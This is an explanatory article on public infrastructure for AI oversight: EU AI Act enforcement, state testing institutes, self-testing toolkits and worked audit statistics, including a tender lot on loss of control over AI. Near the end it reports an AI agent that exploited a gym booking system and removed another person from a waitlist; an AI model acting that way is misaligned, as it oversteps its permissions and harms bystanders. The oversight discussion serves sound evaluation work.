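# Public infrastructure for AI oversight: audit tools, risk assessment systems and datasets

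## What regulators must check and what they need to check it

Public infrastructure for AI oversight is the equipment, paperwork and data that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, can use to check whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their makers comply with the law. It includes testing laboratories, audit software, risk assessment forms, official registers of AI systems and datasets for testing these systems.

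The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's main law on AI, notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a given decision. It may then be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for instance when applying for a public benefit. A person whose claim stalls sees only the decision in her own case, so somebody has to collect and compare thousands of decisions to find out whether the system treats people like her worse than others.

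### From a legal duty to a finding

Testers cannot directly measure compliance with a legal duty like "must not discriminate", so someone has to choose a measurable property to stand for it, such as the share of honest applicants in each ethnic group whom the system treats as suspect. A tester measures that property by running the system on a set of cases and counting the results. The counts, together with a record of how the tester obtained them, are the evidence. An official compares the evidence with the duty and finds that the system breaks the law, that it complies, or that the evidence does not settle the matter.

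Choosing which property to measure is the least technical step and the easiest to get wrong, and people disagree about whether any such measure captures what the law means. Oversight also fails if there are no cases to run the measure on, or if no authority exists to act on the evidence.

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated requirement, and is done by someone independent of those who built the system. One audit may include several evaluations. A company that measures its own system's error rate has evaluated the system but has not audited it. A risk assessment is a structured written judgement of what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and what reduces it.

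Test data must also be kept separate from training data. A system learns from the examples in a training dataset, and a tester uses a test dataset to measure the finished system. *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, describes training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", the internal numbers that training adjusts. It describes testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on sale or into use. Independence matters because, if the training data include test examples (a problem known as contamination), the system can score well by reproducing their answers. Its score is then a poor guide to how it will handle new cases.

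### A worked case: screening benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that reads applications for housing support and flags some of them for investigation. A case officer investigates and decides each flagged application, and the system itself refuses nobody.

This invented system would count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, describes almost the same system and classes it as high-risk even though a human takes over after the flag, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A system that only chooses which office handles a claim is not in this category.

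The duty is to avoid discriminating against a minority ethnic group. To check compliance, an auditor assembles 10,000 past claims that case officers have fully investigated and runs the system on them. The investigations show which applicants were entitled to the money ("honest" claims) and which were not ("wrongful" claims).

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 7,600 | 1,900 |
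| Honest claims the system flagged | 380 (5%) | 285 (15%) |
| Wrongful claims | 400 | 100 |
| Wrongful claims the system missed | 80 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

**The audit tool** computes the percentages. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of wrongful claims that it misses. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to do it separately for each group. The system is right about 92% of the time across all 10,000 claims, and a supplier could truthfully quote that figure without revealing that honest minority applicants are three times as likely to be flagged.

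**The risk assessment** determines which errors matter. The two groups have the same rate of missed claims but different rates of false positives, so an auditor who checked only missed claims would pass the system, while one who checked false positives would report a problem. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which gives a basis for choosing between the two measures. A missed claim costs the agency money, while a false flag delays a payment that an honest household was counting on. If clearing a flag takes six weeks, and one in five households that wait that long falls behind with the rent, then an honest minority applicant has a 3% risk of arrears because of the system (15% × 20%), against 1% for everyone else. The one-in-five figure needs its own evidence.

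**The test dataset** supplies the known answers, which are expensive to obtain. An agency normally investigates only the claims that its system flags and pays the rest, so a wrongful claim that the system misses is recorded as honest. An auditor could use these records to count false alarms but not misses. To estimate the misses, the agency has to pay officers to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

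The dataset must also be large enough. If it had held only 20 honest minority claims and the system had flagged three, the rate would still be 15%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 38%. That range includes the majority's 5%, so the auditor could not confidently say that the groups differed.

The dataset must also record each applicant's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, allows organisations to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion protects the applicants, but anyone repeating the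 check two years later may have to collect the ethnic data again.

**Training data records** help explain the errors. Suppose the supplier trained the system on five years of old claims, some labelled "irregular". The records show that staff applied this label whenever an officer asked for further documents, even if nothing turned out to be wrong. They also show that officers asked more often when papers came from abroad, as minority applicants' papers often did. The system had learned to predict requests for documents, but its buyers thought it predicted wrongful claims.

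The European Commission's *Article 10*, the Act's rules on data, calls for control over where the data came from, how staff labelled them, and what the developers assumed they measured. Such records can suggest a cause for the gap but can't prove it. The supplier can test the suggested cause by relabelling the old claims according to their final outcome, retraining the system and running the 10,000 test claims again. If the gap closes, the original label was probably the cause; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere.

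An official must still decide whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 requires examination for biases likely to lead to such discrimination, but it sets no percentage at which a gap becomes illegal. The agency may argue that the flags serve a legitimate purpose and that no less harmful method would work. The official has to weigh that argument, which can't be settled from the table alone.

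### The EU AI Act and its delayed timetable

The AI Act is the most developed attempt to organise such checks by law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on data, documentation and other matters. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and the rest are largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Only the Commission supervises these models, and it has had the power to evaluate them since August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

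Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in the example the benefits agency. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. For benefits systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself under the European Commission's *Article 43*. Some biometric systems and some regulated products need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation the state has approved to do this work.

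An independent check on the benefits system therefore depends largely on what happens afterwards. Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority to police systems on sale or in use. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give that authority full access to their documentation, training data and test data where its tasks require this. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. Under *Article 77*, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a system. *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate testing support structures at EU level.

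All this depends on technical standards that specify what a provider should measure, and on national authorities with staff to review the results. The Act could not create either one itself, and both came late.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that standards for high-risk AI systems are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without one, the supplier in the example must work out for itself which error rates to report and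 how large its test dataset should be, and the authority has no agreed basis for judging those choices.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June the Future of Life Institute (2026) found that nine states had designated both required kinds of authority, twelve had done so in part and six had designated none. Denmark still had no national supervisor or route for complaints in August, after the Act's general date of application, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

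The EU responded by postponing the dates. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, links it to delays in naming authorities and publishing standards. The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, gives the same reasons in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the legal text. According to Recital 2, late standards and the late establishment of national governance and conformity assessment made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Recital 40 adds that these delays would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk rules. These are the legislators' own justifications, and they concern the burden on companies as much as regulators' inability to check compliance. Still, the EU postponed duties it had already written into law because the means of meeting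 and enforcing them did not yet exist.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; formerly also the date for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits |
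| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the last row, if the agency in the example puts its system into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply. Discrimination law binds the agency in the meantime, but the Act's additional duties, such as keeping track of where training data came from and what the labels meant, may not apply to this system for more than three years.

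There are other shortages besides standards and authorities. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, consulted on AI accountability, respondents complained of too few qualified evaluators and too little access to data and computing power. Some also feared that auditors would go easy on the companies that hire them. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports these complaints and argues that government should help fill the gaps.

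People disagree about how the state should do this. Some think it should test AI systems itself, with its own staff and laboratories. Others think it should supply software and datasets that developers can use to test their own systems. A third group wants it to license private auditors and hold them to a common standard. A fourth wants it to open records and systems to outsiders, so that researchers, journalists and the people affected can investigate for themselves. A state can combine these approaches, as NTIA proposed when it favoured federal support for independent auditors, along with enough testing capacity inside government to act as a backstop when the auditors' work falls short.

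## The case for testing by the state

People who want the state to test AI systems itself start from how little governments know about them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) points out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but convene experts when they want to know something about AI, which is slow and leaves long gaps. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic, wanted governments to measure AI systems regularly and to run the work themselves.

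Face recognition illustrates Whittlestone and Clark's argument. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies and found that performance varied with people's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. The next year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems. It reported large differences between demographic groups and added 1,200 pages on the faults of particular systems. Gender Shades itself relied on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier. Whittlestone and Clark propose running such tests continuously, because suppliers keep retraining their systems and a system that passed one test may later behave differently.

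Whittlestone and Clark preferred that governments keep the core of this work in-house rather than pay a firm for all of it, because officials who choose the questions are more likely to get answers they can use in making policy. Staff who run tests also become experts whom other departments can consult, and a government that owns its datasets and tools can reuse them without going back to a supplier. Outside specialists could still do part of the work, so long as the government set the aims. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests, and lawmakers would keep being surprised and would legislate in haste.

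Under the proposal, governments would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy and would not ask for privileged access to a company's internal technology. That may be enough for face recognition, where a tester needs only to feed in photographs and count the errors. It is less clearly enough for a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, because a customer sees the refusal but cannot tell how much relevant information the model contains or how easily someone could stop it from refusing.

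### Which tests the state should keep

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to find which checks states have kept for themselves in other risky industries. The regimes include aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio device authorisation and the auditing of company accounts.

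Public bodies did more of the work where an audit was what Stein and colleagues call critical, which they judged by four criteria:

- how much harm a failure could do to outsiders;
- how uncertain the risk is;
- how costly it is to verify that a company meets the rules;
- how sensitive the information is that an auditor would see.

Efficiency matters more when a failure would do limited damage and the tests are routine. This is true of radio devices, thousands of which need approval each year, so private laboratories do most of the testing. Private auditors can expand quickly when demand rises, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. Public bodies are slower but more independent.

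Stein and colleagues then applied this to advanced AI. They propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's management procedures and most of its security, and run standard question-and-answer tests. The arrangement need not be permanent. In aviation and medicine, public bodies used their access to learn how to test, wrote what they learned into standards, and over time passed some of the auditing to private firms.

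This evidence shows what states do, and only indirectly what works. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the industry. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes caught more faults than another would have, and they acknowledge that politics and history shaped these regimes too. Their result also depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors, including the four above. Aviation scored 2.4 and accounting 1.4. They could give only a range for advanced AI, from 1.7 to 2.9, which runs from not far above accounting to above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI belongs near the bottom of that range can accept the method and still conclude that private auditors should do most of the testing.

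### How a state test works

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new chatbot would let people with no hacking training break into a hospital's computer network.

A state tester first needs access to the chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also publishes free testing software, gets models from developers by agreement, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does the same. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand access by law. Besides the version customers get, all three testers will also want one without the usual safeguards, because safeguards can fail later.

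Next the institute writes down how the harm would happen, which specialists call threat modelling. An intruder has to find a way in, gain an administrator's rights, move through the network and lock the patient records. If novices today get stuck at the first stage, the institute learns little about how much the chatbot helps them by testing the last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes threat modelling as nascent.

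The institute then builds the test, in this case a sealed-off copy of a hospital network with invented patients and deliberate weaknesses. It keeps the details private so that no developer can train a model on them.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do. A model that fails when asked once may succeed with a code editor, a place to keep notes and many attempts. Suppose it breaks into a computer system on 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An intruder can see whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying, so the larger figure is the one that matters. An institute that can afford only a few attempts will report a figure closer to 5%, which will make the model look safer than it is.

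The institute can run an uplift study to measure how much the chatbot helps a human user. It recruits 120 novices and gives half the chatbot and the other half only an ordinary internet connection. It decides beforehand that a rise of ten percentage points in successful break-ins would call for stronger safeguards. With the chatbot, 21 of 60 people succeed (35%), and without it, 12 of 60 do (20%). The rise of 15 points is over the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so chance could account for all of it. With 480 novices and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 23 points. The institute could then be fairly confident that the chatbot helps, but not that it helps by ten points or more.

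Finally, the institute reports its findings. The developer needs the details to fix the problem, and ministers need the conclusion. The public can be told only part of either, because a full account of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. Neither the British nor the American body licenses models, so the developer decides how to respond to the findings. The AI Office has more power to act on them.

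### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's routine job under *Article 89* of the AI Act is to monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office about the model's provider.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on only two grounds. One is to check compliance when the documents the provider has supplied are insufficient. The other is to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before starting, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The Office's request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

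Once those conditions hold, the European Commission can get extensive access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which settled the details in July 2026, lets it ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access to the infrastructure on which the model runs. The Commission may ask for everything that the provider's own employees can see. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which questions the testers ask and prepare for them next time. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

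Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on initial evidence that the provider has broken the law.

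These powers go well beyond what the UK and US institutes get by agreement, and Whittlestone and Clark chose not to ask for them in 2021. They are also new, and it is still unclear whether a developer will hand over the weights of its best model without challenging the demand in court.

### The €9.08 million tender

The AI Office is buying much of its testing capacity from outside. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a six-lot tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with monitoring general-purpose models. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the values of the first five lots, which leaves about €1.1 million for the sixth.

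| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents | about €1.1 million |

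The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, closely follows the steps of a state test. For each of the five risks, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model the harm and set thresholds. They build new evaluation tools that stay "private to the Commission" and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, brief the AI Office on new developments, and carry out harder work, such as uplift studies, on request. Lot 6 supplies the infrastructure for testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

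Keeping the new tools private guards against contamination. It also meets Whittlestone and Clark's condition for using contractors, since the equipment stays with the government after the contractor leaves. But outside researchers will find it hard to check whether a private test measures what the AI Office thinks it measures.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won lot 1, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It has two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, and the work will last three years. Spread evenly, €1.8 million over three years is €600,000 a year for six organisations to cover four kinds of weapon. FAR.AI will also do adversarial testing under lot 4. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won lot 5 and will build risk models and evaluations to support enforcement, according to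 its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

### New York and Congress

The newest public tester in the United States belongs to New York State. Governor Kathy Hochul announced on 10 November 2026 that the state would open a Center for AI Responsibility and Research. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the center will test frontier systems independently, do research and train safety experts. Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy. *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026) calls it the first center of its kind in the country. Hochul had first announced the plan in January. Tom Secunda, one of the founders of Bloomberg, and other donors gave $30 million for it. The donation pays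 for testers but does not oblige a developer in California to give them a model before release.

Congress could create that obligation. Members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. All three would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and provide for evaluations and a power to stop dangerous models. States could keep their own stricter laws. The proposals otherwise differ a good deal. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have no federal standard to test against.

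A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Evaluators on site could see a model while the company was still training it or using it only internally, which an institute that waits for a finished model cannot do. But the evaluators would depend daily on the cooperation of the people they were checking, and might come to share their point of view. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

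### Money, staff and computing power

The UK comes closest to answering the most practical objection to state testing, which is that states cannot afford to do it properly. Its AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. New York's founding donation is about a third of the British institute's annual funding.

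It is harder to say how many people a state needs. Stein and colleagues scaled the staffing of other American regulators to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, its approximate US size in 2024. AI would need 100 to 200 public auditors at the ratio for medical devices, 600 to 900 at the ratio for aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 at the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity. They call these rough first estimates, and revenue is a poor guide to staffing because a model's sales don't affect how long it takes to test.

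Their more useful estimate is that examining a single threat may take up to a dozen people. Covering the five risks in the EU tender would then take up to 60 people per model, or up to 360 if six developers each had a model ready at the same time. By this estimate, the UK institute could thoroughly examine one or two models at once, but in a busy month it would have to choose among the leading models or test them less deeply.

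The AI Office was still hiring in July 2026, when the European Commission (2026) advertised for contract staff there, with applications due by 8 September. National authorities are worse off, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs by June 2026. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped to draft the Act, had anticipated these problems. In remarks that the Future of Life Institute relayed in 2025, he said that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid better.

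Zenner also worried that governments that invest in AI companies for the sake of growth may hesitate to enforce the law against them, a problem that more money would not solve. The two aims can be closely linked, as in the British package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a way both to scale up home-grown AI firms and to keep the country safe from threats. A government tester that is independent of the developer may still lack independence from a government that wants the developer to succeed.

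### Is voluntary testing enough?

Some people think that legal powers would add little because developers already have reasons to let a government test their models. Intelligence agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no company does, and a fault found before release is cheaper to fix than one that causes a scandal. A developer that cooperates voluntarily may also explain how its model works, which it has less reason to do under legal compulsion. The British institute has tested leading models before release without any law that obliges developers to provide them, which supports this view.

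However, that record covers only the companies that agreed to testing. An institute that depends on goodwill cannot make a developer hand over a model early enough for a thorough test, or supply a version without safeguards, and it may worry that publishing harsh findings will lose it access to the next model. The companies with the most to hide are also the most likely to decline. *The Closing Window* adds that, without any duty to report, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. At a minimum, the paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for employees who speak out.

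Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow, following security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's access depends on good relations with companies that a new law would bind, so they might be less open with it if it became a regulator. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can start with what Article 92 calls a "structured dialogue" about a provider's internal tests and safeguards, and can demand access if the answers are inadequate. A provider that knows this has more reason to be helpful in the dialogue, even if the AI Office seldom uses the power.

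### Sharing the work

States can reduce the cost by sharing laboratories, such as the EU-level testing structures under Article 84 of the AI Act. Under EU product-safety law, facilities of this kind test products for national authorities and develop new methods of analysis. The AI structures must also give independent technical or scientific advice when market surveillance authorities, the Board or the Commission request it. Preparations began with the European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), a call for proposals that covered a suite of tests and training for national authorities.

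This could help a great deal with the benefits system in the earlier example. A small country's authority might have no staff able to run 10,000 old claims through the system and analyse the errors, but it could send the job to a shared structure. The authority would still have to know what to ask for and decide what the result meant in law, so a country that has not designated an authority would have no one to do this.

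Governments also test together across borders. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in late 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. Small differences in method affected the scores. Exercises in 2025 covered other languages and AI agents. For one institute to rely on another's result instead of repeating the test, both have to agree on details such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. So far, the joint work has helped more with identifying those details than with reducing the number of tests each institute has to run.

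Contractors are the quickest way to add capacity. In October 2024, the UK institute awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund that would buy evaluations from outside. It wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its collection, according to the contract notice published by Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. But few organisations can test frontier models, and developers hire them too. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must therefore consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule the expert out. The provider can object to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts about the expert's independence arise later. Applying these rules strictly would exclude many of the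 people who know most about testing, but applying them loosely would bring back the conflict of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid.

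## The case for public software that developers use to test themselves

A government that cannot hire enough testers can write test software once and give it to every developer. Singapore has gone furthest with this idea. In May 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data protection commission launched AI Verify, a free toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems and produce a report. A year later they published the code, and IMDA set up a subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, to develop such tools with industry.

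The main attraction is that test results become comparable. If two suppliers measure bias with different formulas, a buyer cannot tell whose system is fairer. The launch announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), offered companies "a common basis to declare results". The software also costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a state laboratory needs more staff for each model it examines. A small firm that could not design its own tests gets a working set for free. The AI Verify Foundation explains that the toolkit runs on the company's own computers, so the firm need not share its model or its customers' data.

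Common tools can also reduce paperwork. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes tables that match AI Verify's checks to NIST's risk management framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so that a company can use the same evidence for all three.

### One test, from prompts to report

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's software for testing chatbots and other applications built on large language models. The guide to an early version, *aiverify-moonshot*, includes the full recipe for one test, which measures how readily a system produces abusive text when prompted with it.

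The test uses a dataset of toxic phrases and a template that turns each phrase into a request to complete a sentence. Moonshot sends these requests to the system being tested through a connector, a short piece of code that links Moonshot to a model hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or the company itself. A second program, a toxicity classifier, then rates the answers for toxicity, and Moonshot turns the resulting score into a grade, from A for 0 to 19 to E for 80 to 100. If the score is the percentage of toxic answers, a system can give toxic answers to almost one request in five and still get an A.

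Moonshot logs every prompt and answer and charts the results for a report. The log is more useful to a regulator than the grade, because an official can read the answers and judge whether the classifier graded them correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which the institute now develops with Meridian Labs, has much the same parts: datasets, scorers and a log viewer. It can also test agents and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

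AI Verify itself was built for an older kind of AI, models that classify or predict from tables and images. The benefits system in the earlier example is one such model. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests*, the user supplies the data and the model and names the sensitive features, such as ethnic origin. Given the 10,000 past claims, the toolkit could calculate the false positive rate for each group.

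### What the tools measure and what they take from documents

| Tool | Measured by running the system | Covered only through documents | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Toolkit 2.0 | Fairness, explainability, robustness | Eight other principles, including safety, security and accountability | None |
| Moonshot, current version | False statements, undesirable content, data leaks, resistance to hostile prompts | Wider governance, through a separate checklist application | The company sets its own |
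| Inspect | Whatever the chosen evaluation covers, such as coding, reasoning or behaviour | Nothing | None |

The word "safety" in an AI Verify report therefore needs careful reading. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, updated in May 2025 to cover generative AI, has 106 checks under 11 principles. The toolkit's technical tests, listed in the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, cover three of those principles. Companies meet the 89 checks under the other eight with evidence such as an internal policy on what to tell consumers. Like a risk questionnaire, such evidence shows that a policy exists but not whether anyone follows it.

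Singapore deliberately set no common pass mark. The 2022 announcement stated that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines that Moonshot helps companies follow. It tells each organisation to choose its own threshold before testing, because an invented fact does less harm in a poem than in medical advice. For illegal content, it recommends a threshold of zero failures.

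One example in the guidelines is Litmus, which tests chatbots for Singapore's government agencies with 1,600 prompts. By default, a chatbot passes if 95% of its answers are safe, which allows 80 unsafe answers, but even one failure in a category such as harmful specialist advice calls for investigation.

Small tests also miss rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but a system that answers all 50 safely could still fail up to about 6% of the time, at a 95% confidence level. The guidelines also estimate that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. If failures are independent, it would take about 92,000, and a test with 10,000 would find no failures 37% of the time.

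### Trying the tools on real applications

Between February and May 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and an assistant for detecting money laundering. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 16 of the 17 applications were already in live use.

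The pilot's results weaken the argument that public software makes test results comparable. Testers mostly wrote test cases for the particular use and rarely used ready-made datasets, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that nobody has the "right" test data to hand. If two companies run the same software on different questions, their scores cannot be compared. Testing also needed human experts at every stage, so free software removes only part of the cost for a small firm. Outside specialists took part in every test, so the pilot provides little evidence of what a company would find, or admit to, on its own.

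A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and had tested 30 applications by May 2026, according to The Edge Singapore. There is less evidence that companies are adopting the software on their own. The package-tracking site depscope lists 26 downloads a week on its *aiverify-moonshot* page. That count excludes the current version, which IMDA distributes in another form. The current version can rerun its tests automatically whenever a developer updates an application.

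IMDA published the first full version of its guidelines in January 2026 and added a kit for AI agents in October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an incident that shows why agents need different tests. Someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test of the result alone might count this as a success. Testers using the new kit check the log to see which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. Companies are then supposed to keep monitoring and retesting the agent, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

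### What a self-run report leaves open

Suppose the benefits agency also buys a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. The supplier reports to the regulator that 191 of 200 answers were safe, or 95.5%, against a threshold of 95%. From the report, the regulator learns which risks the supplier considered and, if it gets the log, which questions the chatbot handled badly. It also has a specific claim that others can try to reproduce, but it has to take several things on trust.

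**The supplier may have tested a different version from the one it sells.** The software could compute a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and record it in a digitally signed log. The regulator could then compare it with the fingerprint of the product on sale. This would suit AI Verify, which reads the model as a file. Moonshot sends questions over a connection and receives only the answers. There, the fingerprint would have to cover the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, because the supplier can change any of them without changing the connection.

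A signature shows only that nobody has altered the log since it was signed, so a supplier that controls both the software and the signing key can sign a false log. The key should therefore belong to the regulator or an outside tester who watches the run.

**The supplier may have left out bad runs.** Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose each answer has a 7% chance of being unsafe. The chatbot's true score is then 93% and it should fail, but it would reach 95% by luck on about 17% of runs. Without forging anything, a supplier that ran the test ten times and reported only the best result would have an 84% chance of passing.

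The authority could require suppliers to announce each official run in advance and submit every result. That would stop them from discarding official runs, but they could still run the test privately first, since anyone can download the software. A rerun by the authority works better, because a chatbot that passed by luck would fail the rerun about 83% of the time.

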